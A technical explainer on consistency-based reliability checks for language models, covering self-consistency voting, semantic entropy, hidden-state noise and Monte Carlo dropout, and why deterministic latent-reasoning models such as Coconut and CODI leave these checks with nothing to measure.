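# Deterministic latent reasoning and the sampling that consistency checks need

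## How consistency checks work and why latent reasoning disrupts them

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. A common way to catch wrong answers is to ask the model the same question several times and check how well the answers agree. Any method that scores reliability this way is a *consistency monitor*. These methods need no retraining or labelled examples, and some need only the model's text output.

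Consistency checks need repeated runs that can come out differently. Ordinary language models provide these by default, so the requirement is easy to overlook. Since 2024, researchers have been building models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors (lists of numbers passed from one step to the next) and produce words only when they reach the answer. Most of these *latent reasoning* models compute the vector steps deterministically. If one of them is asked the same question ten times, it repeats the same reasoning each time, so agreement among its answers is very little evidence of whether that reasoning was any good.

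### Token sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model turns the question and the text so far into a *hidden state*, a vector with hundreds or thousands of components. It multiplies this vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks the next token either by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or by sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities.

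A number called the *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. In the formula that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives, the software divides each logit $u$ by the temperature $t$ before the softmax:

$$p(\text{token } l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Lower temperatures tend to give better but less varied text.

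Each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so one unusual draw early in the reasoning can change everything after it. Training also shaped the probabilities used for each draw. When an ordinary model splits its answers between two options, the split comes from a distribution the model computed, which is the main reason to think it reflects something about the model.

### Self-consistency

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering. The usual practice was to decode one chain greedily and accept its answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single chain with a vote. The method samples $m$ outputs, splits each into a reasoning path $r_i$ and a final answer $a_i$, ignores the paths, and returns the most frequent answer, $\arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i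 = a)$.

In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different arithmetic. The vote relies on the hypothesis that correct chains agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones, even when their reasoning differs. Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

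In the same experiments, the percentage of samples that agreed with the winning answer correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues proposed treating low agreement as a sign that the model has low confidence.

Their side experiments are more relevant to latent reasoning than the headline result, because they help show where the variety has to come from. On LaMDA-137B, another Google model, a single greedy chain got 17.1% of GSM8K right. Voting over greedy answers from 40 shuffled orderings of the prompt's examples raised this to only 19.2%, while voting over 40 chains sampled from one prompt raised it to 27.7%. Voting also helped less when the prompts had the model write bare equations instead of sentences, raising accuracy from 5.0% to 6.5%, though the low starting point makes this comparison rough. The suggested explanation was that short chains leave less room for diversity.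 A model whose reasoning contains no tokens is the limiting case of a short chain.

### Semantic entropy

A vote requires answers that software can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Free-form answers rarely match, even when they mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore measures disagreement in meaning, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) develops the method further. The method has three steps.

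The first is to sample. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, changing only the random seed between runs, and one more at temperature 0.1 as the answer to test.

The next step is to group the answers. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A smaller language model judges entailment. The classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used matched their hand labels about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another. But in one of the later examples, the grouping step separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so wrongly flagged a correct answer.

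The last step computes the entropy of the groups,

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. The natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Over the three strings the entropy is 0.94 nats, which looks like a good deal of doubt. Over the two meanings it is 0.33.

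There are two ways to compute $p(c)$, and the difference becomes important once the reasoning moves into vectors. The standard version weights groups by likelihood. It multiplies the token probabilities in each answer to get the answer's probability (in practice usually with a correction for length), adds up the answer probabilities within each group, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The count-only version, which Farquhar and colleagues call "discrete" semantic entropy, sets $p(c)$ to the fraction of samples in the group, so it needs only the text of the answers.

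Say ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two. The count-only entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}.$$

If the token probabilities in those groups added up to 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, rescaling would give 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and the likelihood-weighted entropy would be 0.73. The count-only entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when all ten answers are different. Both versions give 0 if the answers are identical, because one group then holds all the probability. When answers are plain numbers, grouping is trivial and the count-only score is the *answer entropy*, the entropy of the frequencies of the distinct final answers.

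Farquhar and colleagues found that their method performs similarly with or without the probabilities, and they used counts alone for GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities at the time. In self-consistency, weighting each PaLM vote by its length-normalised probability also made little difference, giving 74.1% on GSM8K against 74.4% for the plain vote, because the model assigned its various outputs roughly equal probabilities. The number of distinct meanings alone also helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the 2023 experiments on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

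However, the count-based estimate tends to fall below the true entropy because small samples miss rare answers, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten draws. So a score of zero from an ordinary model may only mean that the sample was too small. More draws would fix that, but only if the model's answers can vary between draws.

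### Kinds of uncertainty and measures of success

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity or variation in the data. For example, a question with several acceptable answers stays uncertain however much the model has learned.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as an estimator of aleatoric uncertainty over meanings, even though people use it to find out what a model doesn't know, which suggests epistemic uncertainty. All the samples come from one model with one set of weights, so their spread describes that model's output distribution and leaves out any doubt about whether the weights are right. Kuhn and colleagues note that measuring the epistemic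 part requires a different quantity, a mutual information, which takes a lot of compute to estimate for large models. The 2024 work does not separate the two.

The check targets *confabulation*, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that an irrelevant detail like the random seed can change it. For example, when asked which protein a certain cancer drug targets, one model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one under identical instructions. But a model that learned a falsehood from its training data will repeat it in every sample, score near zero and pass the check. Consistency monitors miss these errors even when the sampler works perfectly.

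Researchers mostly test a monitor by checking whether its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is *AUROC*, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for prompting the model to judge whether its own answer is true. Semantic entropy is therefore useful but far from reliable. Its AUROC also depends on the sampling temperature. On TriviaQA it was highest at a temperature of 0.5, where the answers were varied enough to disagree but still accurate enough to be worth comparing.

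*Pass@N* is the share of questions for which at least one of $N$ samples is correct. This is the accuracy a perfect selector could achieve with those samples, and it can rise without the monitor improving. In the 5/3/2 example, if the answer given by two samples is correct, the question counts as a success for pass@10 even though the majority vote is wrong. A source of noise that scatters answers widely can therefore score well on pass@N even if the scatter doesn't indicate which questions are hard for the model.

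*Answer rate* is the share of questions that a system answers when it may abstain. Researchers normally report it with the accuracy on the answered questions, since a useful monitor should raise that accuracy as the system declines more of the doubtful ones.

The literature on latent reasoning uses the word "coverage" for both of these last two measures. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the fraction of problems that at least one sampled trajectory solves, which is pass@N. *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) uses it for the fraction of queries that the system answers. Under the first definition, 90% coverage means that the samples contained a correct answer to 90% of the problems. Under the second, it means that the system answered 90% of the queries, and most of those answers may be wrong.

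### Coconut and CODI

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the model that most of this literature builds on. At each step, an ordinary model converts its last hidden state into probabilities, selects a token, and uses the vector for that token (its *embedding*) as the next input. Coconut skips these steps and uses the last hidden state itself as the next input. A vector used this way is a *continuous thought*, and the sequence of them before the answer is the *latent trajectory*.

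In the notation of You and colleagues, with $x$ for the question and $h_t$ for the thought at step $t$, the loop is

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_{1:t}, x).$$

The function $f$ is the trained network. A special marker after the question starts the loop, and a second marker ends it after a fixed number of steps (six in the GSM8K experiments). The model then writes ordinary text. Hao and colleagues also tried using a small classifier to determine when to stop, but it worked about as well, so they kept the fixed length for simplicity. They trained the model by starting with written-out reasoning and replacing its steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time.

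*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also feeds hidden states back for six steps, but during training one network solves each problem both with written reasoning and with vectors. Training pulls the hidden state just before the answer in the vector version towards the corresponding state in the written version. At inference, the software inserts the end marker after the sixth thought, and the model then decodes its answer as ordinary text.

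### Where the random draw goes

The step that Coconut removes is the one that contained the random draw. Nothing in $h_{t+1} = f(h_{1:t}, x)$ is random, and the same $x$ yields the same six vectors every time. Hao and colleagues state that the next-token distribution is "not defined" while the model is in latent mode. Software can still push a continuous thought through the output matrix and inspect the probabilities that result, but the model's next step makes no use of them. (Soft tokens, which feed back a probability-weighted average of word embeddings, also remove the draw, while some embedding-space generators, which predict vectors for whole chunks of text, take a random seed by design.)

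Probability comes back with the answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the model's output distribution in a form that shows this. Lightly simplified, with $K$ latent steps and answer tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it is

$$p(y \mid x, h_{1:K}) = \prod_m p(y_m \mid x, h_{1:K}, y_{<m}).$$

The thoughts $h_{1:K}$ appear to the right of the bar as fixed conditions, and only the answer tokens have probabilities. One can still sample those tokens at a temperature above zero, a procedure called *answer-stage sampling* from here on. But every sample then starts from the same trajectory, as Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*. If the computation went wrong at the third thought, every sampled answer inherits the error.

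Latent reasoning leaves far fewer places where sampling can introduce variation. On GSM8K, the chain-of-thought model in the Coconut experiments generated an average of 25.0 tokens per problem. Coconut averaged 8.2 positions, six of which were continuous thoughts, so only about two could be sampled, both after the reasoning had ended. Latent reasoning also limits the likelihood-weighted form of semantic entropy. A written chain of thought has a computable probability, whereas a latent trajectory has none, so only the few answer tokens can contribute to the weights.

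Greedy decoding of the answer removes even this remaining variation, and Hao and colleagues used it in all their experiments. Coconut got 34.1% of GSM8K right that way, or roughly 450 of the 1,319 test problems, and got the other 870 or so wrong. A consistency monitor that ran each question ten times would get ten identical answers to each one, so both versions of semantic entropy would be 0 nats for correct and incorrect answers alike. With every score tied, AUROC is 0.5 (ties count as half). Pass@N stays at 34.1% whether $N$ is 1 or 1,000. An abstention rule based on entropy can only answer every question or none. Worse, unanimous agreement counts as the strongest evidence of reliability in a consistency check, so an operator who didn't know how the model worked would see perfect confidence on every question.

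Greedy decoding is part of the problem, since an ordinary model would also score zero everywhere under it. But raising the temperature makes an ordinary model's reasoning vary, while the reasoning in Coconut or CODI stays the same. In the CODI experiments, Shen and colleagues averaged their chain-of-thought baseline over ten runs at temperature 0.1, but took the results for Coconut and CODI from a single run, on the grounds that these models are deterministic.

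Computation on real hardware is not quite deterministic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that greedy decoding can give different results across runs because of limited numerical precision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, an ordinary text model, received one fixed prompt under greedy decoding, alone and in batches of various sizes. The output matched the solo run in every batch except one of eight identical prompts, where it diverged at token 58. The cause, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), is that computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and the batch influences that order. A changed digit canLead to a different token when the top two scores are nearly equal.

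A latent reasoner on the same kind of hardware presumably has similar rounding differences, so its measured entropy might be slightly above zero on a few questions. Near-ties are arguably a form of uncertainty, but the flips they produce can't substitute for sampling, because they depend on what else the server was processing and can't be drawn independently on request.

So the variation has to come from somewhere else, usually from *added noise*, which is randomness injected into the hidden states at inference, in a model that wasn't trained to produce varied outputs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTS* that such perturbations make the runs differ but don't define an explicit sampling distribution over latent thoughts. Someone also has to choose the *noise scale*, which sets the strength of the perturbations. At zero, every question has zero entropy, and with enough noise,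 answers should start to vary even on questions the model handles well.

Temperature is also adjustable, and semantic entropy is sensitive to it. But at temperature 1, samples follow the probabilities the model computes. Gaussian noise on a Coconut trajectory has no equivalent setting. Training did not include this noise, so there is no particular scale at which the spread of answers reflects the model rather than the experimenter's choice of scale.

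## What disagreement measures under each source of noise: the derivations

A few lines of algebra show why temperature has a natural setting but the noise scale does not. Dropout has a separate theory, intended to give its randomness a meaning that plain noise lacks.

### Token sampling as a function plus noise

Software can sample a token by adding noise to the logits and taking the largest. For each token in the vocabulary, it picks a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes $\epsilon = -\log(-\log u)$, which follows the Gumbel distribution. It adds each token's $\epsilon_i$ to that token's log-probability and selects the highest total. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, use this trick to train models that reason in soft tokens, and they state the identity behind it:

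$$\Pr\left(j = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + \epsilon_i)\right) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Logits can replace log-probabilities here because the two differ by the same constant for every token. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and their uniform draws are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The Gumbel values are about 0.37, 2.25 and −0.19, which gives totals of 2.37, 3.25 and −0.19. The middle token has the largest total, so it is chosen. Over many draws, it is chosen with exactly its softmax probability, about 24%.

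The proof is short. A Gumbel variable falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. For token $j$, with logit $a_j$, to win with a total of $x$, every other total must be below $x$. Multiplying the density for $j$ by those probabilities and integrating gives

$$e^{a_j}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\left(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{a_i}\right)dx = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}.$$

An ordinary model is also a deterministic function of the question and the Gumbel noise used to sample its tokens. With that noise held fixed, its chain of thought is as repeatable as a Coconut trajectory. The model differs from a latent reasoner with added noise in how training treats the noise.

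Dividing the logits by a temperature $t$ has the same effect as multiplying the Gumbel noise by $t$, so temperature is a noise scale. Pretraining computes the loss with the softmax at temperature 1, so it fits the logits to noise of scale 1. If one of two continuations follows a context 73% of the time in the training data, the loss is lowest when its logit is 1 higher than the other's, because with that gap it is chosen in 73% of draws. Later stages of training may fit the logits to something other than text frequencies, but the softmax still defines what a logit gap means. An operator who samples at temperature 0.5 halves the noise scale used in training, and does so equally for every question.

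### Noise on a hidden state

Now take a latent reasoner that answers a two-option question greedily. Let $D(h)$ be the logit of its preferred answer minus the logit of the alternative, as a function of the hidden state $h$. Without noise, $D(h)$ equals some positive margin $m$. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient of $D$ at $h$, which measures how fast the margin can change as the hidden state moves. Add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $s$ in every component. For small noise,

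$$D(h+\epsilon) \approx m + \nabla D(h)\cdot\epsilon.$$

The last term is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $s\,g$. The answer flips when the total drops below zero, which happens with probability

$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s\,g}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

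This is a special case of an expansion that You and colleagues give for Gaussian noise. Their output variance is $J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}$, where $J$ is the matrix of the network's sensitivities and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. With a single output and equal noise in all directions, this variance reduces to $s^2g^2$. Their sampler adds fresh noise at every latent step, so $g^2$ is then the sum of the squared sensitivities to the noise at each step.

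Suppose two questions have the same margin, $m = 1$, so the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.73 on both, but $g = 2$ on the steep question and $g = 0.5$ on the flat one. Token sampling at temperature 1 would produce the other answer 27% of the time on both questions. Hidden-state noise with $s = 0.8$ flips the answer to the steep question with probability $\Phi(-0.625)$, about 27%, and the answer to the flat one with probability $\Phi(-2.5)$, about 0.6%. Ten noisy runs on the flat question will all agree about 94% of the time.

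The match with token sampling on the steep question is a coincidence of the chosen scale. Reproducing the 27% on the flat question would take $s = 3.2$, and no single value of $s$ works for both questions. Recovering the model's own probabilities would require setting the noise separately for each question, in inverse proportion to $g$.

Changing the scale moves the flip rates across almost their whole range:

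| Noise scale $s$ | Steep question ($g=2$) | Flat question ($g=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 16% | about 0% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 40% | 16% |
| 10 | 48% | 42% |

The bottom row only shows the limit of the formula, since noise that strong would take most networks far outside the range where a linear approximation holds.

### What survives a change of scale

The absolute level of disagreement depends on $s$. Consider a monitor that flags any question whose answer entropy exceeds 0.5 nats. It flags the steep question at $s = 0.8$, where the entropy is 0.58, but not at $s = 0.5$, where the entropy is 0.44, even though the model and the question are the same. If an operator chooses $s$ and the threshold using labelled examples, the scores may predict errors quite well, but the link between 0.5 nats and errors then comes from the labels.

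The ranking of questions by flip probability is the same at every noise scale $s$ small enough for the linear approximation. The flip probability depends on the question only through the ratio $m/g$, and a lower ratio gives more flips at every such $s$. This ratio is approximately the distance from the hidden state to the nearest point at which the model would change its answer. Since AUROC uses only the order of the scores, a monitor could in principle have the same AUROC at many different noise scales.

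In practice, ranking the questions by disagreement requires enough samples to detect the order. At $s = 0.1$, each question gives ten identical answers, so they tie. At $s = 10$, ten runs can barely distinguish 48% from 42%. The useful range of $s$ is somewhere in between.

Outside the linear regime, even the true order can reverse. For example, one question's boundary might be 0.5 units away in one direction, with the other answer confined to a thin slice that ends at 0.7. Noise with $s = 0.5$ lands in the slice about 8% of the time and almost never flips the flat question above. With $s = 2$, most draws that cross the boundary land beyond the slice, where the answer is the original one. The flip rate falls to 4%, while the flat question's rises to 16%.

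Ranking questions by $m/g$ also gives a different order from ranking them by the model's own confidence. A question with $m = 3$ and $g = 6$ flips 27% of the time at $s = 0.8$, although the model gives its answer a probability of 95%. A question with $m = 0.1$ and $g = 0.05$ flips 0.6% of the time at the same $s$, so a monitor would report near-perfect agreement even though the model gives its answer a probability close to 50%.

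That could be a defect or an advantage, depending on whether the sensitivity $g$ is related to anything a user cares about. It might be, since *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that inputs unlike the training data often lie near decision boundaries and are less robust to perturbation. If wrong answers behave the same way, closeness to a boundary is a useful warning. Whether they do is an empirical question about trained networks, because the algebra would hold even if $g$ had nothing to do with what a network knows.

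Researchers also cannot carry a value of $s$ from one model to another. If one network's hidden states are ten times larger than another's, and its later weights compensate, then its $g$ is ten times smaller and the same noise has a tenth of the effect. You et al. recommend values of 0.5 to 0.7 for latent reasoners built on GPT-2 and 0.01 to 0.03 for those built on Llama-3.2-1B. They tuned the scale to maximise pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct, and not to make the disagreement rate equal the probability of error.

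### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Dropout started as a training technique that randomly switches off units at each step to keep them from relying too heavily on each other. Engineers normally turn it off at inference. *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves it on, runs the same input several times, and treats the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

The case for doing so comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Bayesian prediction does not commit to one set of weights. It averages over all possible weights $\omega$, in proportion to how plausible the training data $\mathcal{D}$ make them:

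$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\,p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\,d\omega.$$

The distribution $p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the *posterior*, and its width is epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense. Nobody can compute it for a large network, so Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$. To draw from $q$, one takes the learned weight matrix $M_i$ of each layer and sets random columns to zero:

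$$W_i = M_i \cdot \text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i).$$

Here each $z_{i,j}$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and a zero switches off one unit. The best $q$ of this form minimises

$$-\int q(\omega)\,\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,d\omega + \text{KL}\left(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\right),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and outputs, $p(\omega)$ is the *prior* (the distribution over weights before any data), and KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The first term is small when the masked networks fit the data. Estimating it with one random mask per training example yields the ordinary dropout loss. The second term works out, approximately, as weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. So on this argument, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted an approximate posterior without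 meaning to. Each random mask at inference is a draw from it, and the variance across runs, plus a constant for noise in the data, estimates the predictive variance.

One of their demonstrations used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. For an input far beyond the training data, a network with dropout switched off confidently predicted an implausible value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the predictions were still implausible but spread widely enough to show that the network was uncertain.

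If the argument holds, dropout has what Gaussian noise lacks, namely a training objective that gives the randomness a meaning.

### Spread that does not shrink with data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper that the spread from dropout does not. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correct and extend that analysis for a network simple enough to solve by hand. Its output is the sum of $K$ weights, each of which dropout removes with probability $p_d$, and training fits it to $n$ observations with mean $\bar{y}$. At the optimum, the variance of the output is

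$$\text{Var}[f] = \frac{K\,p_d(1-p_d)\,\bar{y}^2}{(K - K p_d + p_d)^2}.$$

In the formula, the variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the quantity it predicts, but not on the number of observations or their scatter. A network predicting 100 would therefore have a hundred times the variance of one predicting 10.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked this with $K = 500$ and 3,200 observations centred on 10. The formula gives a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at 0.5. When the observations had a standard deviation of 1, the trained networks gave 0.058 and 0.214. With ten times that scatter they gave 0.076 and 0.249, somewhat higher, which Verdoja and Kyrki attribute to sampling noise. The textbook Bayesian variance for an estimated mean (known noise, flat prior) is the data variance divided by $n$, or about 0.0003 and 0.031 for the two datasets.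 The added scatter therefore raises the Bayesian variance a hundredfold, but the dropout variance by no more than about a third.

A larger network in the same experiments was trained on noisy data around a constant, with a bias term (an added constant) in its last layer. It learned to produce its output from the bias alone, with its other weights at zero. Dropout therefore didn't change the output, and the variance fell to zero.

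Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version of the objection. If every item in a training set is copied a thousand times, the average loss for any given weights stays the same, so the same weights are optimal and neither the dropout rate nor the spread changes. A Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would become far more certain. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", but it holds for the ordinary reason that the data do not affect the dropout rate.

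Gal largely accepts the point. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) call the fixed rate a "degeneracy" and argue that training has to fit the rate because it is part of the approximation. Earlier work had chosen the rate by trying several values on validation data. Their method replaces the on/off mask with a smooth one, based on a softened form of the Gumbel trick, so that gradient descent can learn the rate. The KL term then includes an entropy that pushes the rate towards 0.5. This push weakens in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of data points $N$ grows, and fitting the data then moves the rate towards zero.

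They tested this on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic spread fell and the estimate of the noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. So the spread responds to data when the dropout rate is learned in training, although these final rates seem high for a straight line after 10,000 observations. Osband and colleagues note that the method doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation improves or how far it remains from exact inference.

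*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) instead treats the random masks as part of the model and puts the prior on the underlying weights, which leads to a similar training objective. There is then no reason to expect the randomness of the masks to shrink with more data. The drawback for uncertainty estimation is that the spread across masks no longer measures uncertainty about the weights.

### Is the approximation Bayesian at all?

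Fitting the dropout rate does not change the shape of $q$. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) examines that shape on a regression problem with ten weights, where the exact posterior has a closed form. Dropout either keeps or drops each weight, so $q$ puts all its probability on $2^{10} = 1024$ possible networks. None of them matched the true model, so the true model had probability zero under $q$, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. Ordinary Gaussian approximations had KL divergences between about 0.8 and 4.2.

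In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani trace an ill-defined objective to the same kind of mismatch between the approximating distribution and the posterior. Two of them contributed to the theory they criticise, Ghahramani through the original derivation and Hron through *Concrete Dropout*.

The infinite divergence is a minor problem for a consistency monitor, which only needs the predictions to spread in the right places. Any finite collection of networks, even a carefully trained ensemble, puts zero probability on the exact true weights. Another objection from Le Folgoc and colleagues matters more here. The exact posterior in their example has a single peak, while dropout always produces many. The positions of those peaks follow mechanically from deleting weights, so the data don't affect how the candidate networks differ from one another. Le Folgoc and colleagues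 suggest interpreting dropout as a change to the model instead. Each weight gets an on/off switch, and training finds a single best value for the weight but doesn't update the switches' prior distribution. The user sets that prior by choosing the dropout rate, which ranges from zero, where nothing is removed and all runs agree, to one, where everything is removed.

A defender can accept much of this. Gal's thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, itself interprets dropout as an approximation to the posterior under a "spike and slab" prior, which gives each weight some chance of being exactly zero. The dispute is over whether an approximation should be called a posterior when its switches are not fitted to the data.

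A more modest defence is that the scores may rank inputs correctly even if their size means little. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes experiments in which Monte Carlo dropout compressed estimates of epistemic uncertainty into a narrow range. Such estimates might be good enough for picking the highest-scoring item, but the experimenters wanted meaningful absolute scores and switched to a richer approximation. Hidden-state noise may also give a usable ranking, but the size of its scores means little because the experimenter sets their level.

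### Models trained without dropout

All of this applies only to networks trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires such training because minimizing the dropout loss fits the masked networks to the data. If a network was trained without dropout, its masked versions were never fitted to the data. Switching units off at inference then produces damaged copies of one network, and there is no reason to regard them as alternatives that the data also support.

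Many popular language models fall into this category. The Llama family, for example, has no dropout layers, as Liu and colleagues point out. When they added dropout at inference anyway, removing 1% of the outputs of the upper feed-forward blocks, accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 70.11% to 67.50%. With additive noise, which was also absent from training, accuracy was 70.83%. They guess that noise perturbs information while dropout deletes it. Keeping accuracy intact is a reasonable minimum requirement for a set of "plausible alternative models", and dropout failed it even at a 1% rate. Additive noise met the requirement, but that does not make the noise a posterior, because a change that had no effect on any answer would also meet it.

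For a latent reasoner, then, the Bayesian argument depends on whether dropout was active during training, in which layers and at what rate. Choosing a new rate at inference also invalidates the argument, since the weights were fitted to a different one. You et al. selected both their dropout rates and their noise scales by pass@64.

In the Bayesian reading, each mask corresponds to one possible network, which should work through the whole problem. The sampler that You and colleagues specify draws a new mask at each latent step, so a six-step trajectory passes through six different networks. The resulting spread reflects what happens when the network changes partway through the reasoning, so it doesn't quite measure whether plausible networks would reach different answers.

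### Activation noise, bias noise and the labels

Most layers of a neural network multiply their input by a weight matrix $W$ and add a bias vector $b$. Adding noise to the result is the same as adding it to the bias:

$$(Wh + b) + \epsilon = Wh + (b + \epsilon).$$

If the layer has no bias, the noise acts as a bias that was zero in the trained network. So if $\epsilon$ stays the same for the whole run, a noisy run of one network is also a noise-free run of a slightly different network.

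Liu and colleagues build their method on this equivalence. They draw one noise vector per sampled answer and reuse it for every token and every perturbed layer, so that each answer comes from one altered model. Changing activations is also much cheaper than changing weights, because a single batch can then contain many altered models. They argue further that noise on the weights has a similar effect. If the same $\epsilon$ is added to every weight leading into unit $i$, then

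$$\sum_j (W_{ij} + \epsilon)\,h_j + b_i = \sum_j W_{ij}h_j + \Big(b_i + \epsilon \sum_j h_j\Big),$$

which is bias noise multiplied by the sum of the inputs. This needs the sum to be about the same for every input, and the weights into a unit to share one draw. With independent noise on each weight, the effective bias noise would grow with the length of the vector $h$ instead.

Because of this equivalence, we can't tell from where the noise enters whether the uncertainty it represents is epistemic or aleatoric. Liu and colleagues call the effect of activation noise epistemic because they regard it as a change to the model, while You and colleagues call Gaussian noise on latent thoughts aleatoric because it comes from outside and acts on the model's inputs. A single vector added to a hidden state fits both descriptions.

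How often the noise is redrawn doesn't settle whether it is epistemic either. You et al. redraw their Gaussian noise at every step, so no fixed bias vector reproduces a whole trajectory. That counts against calling the noise a draw from a distribution over models, but their dropout masks also change at every step, and they call dropout epistemic.

We can check whether each label applies. Noise is aleatoric if it matches real variation in the data. The term fits the straight-line experiment by Gal and colleagues, where the model inferred the noise level from the observations and came close to the true value of 1. Gaussian noise on a Coconut trajectory has no such variation to match. The continuous thoughts are exact outputs of a computation, with no measurement error to imitate, and a question with one reading and one correct answer gets the same noise as an ambiguous one.

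Noise is epistemic if the altered models vary about as much as the training data allow. Liu and colleagues argue that a narrow distribution around the trained weights should be a fair substitute for the posterior, because posteriors narrow as data accumulate and language models train on enormous amounts of data. This argument supports using small noise but doesn't determine how small it should be. Their default noise is also uniform between 0 and a maximum $\alpha$, so the trained bias is at the edge of the distribution instead of its centre, although they tried a centred version as well.

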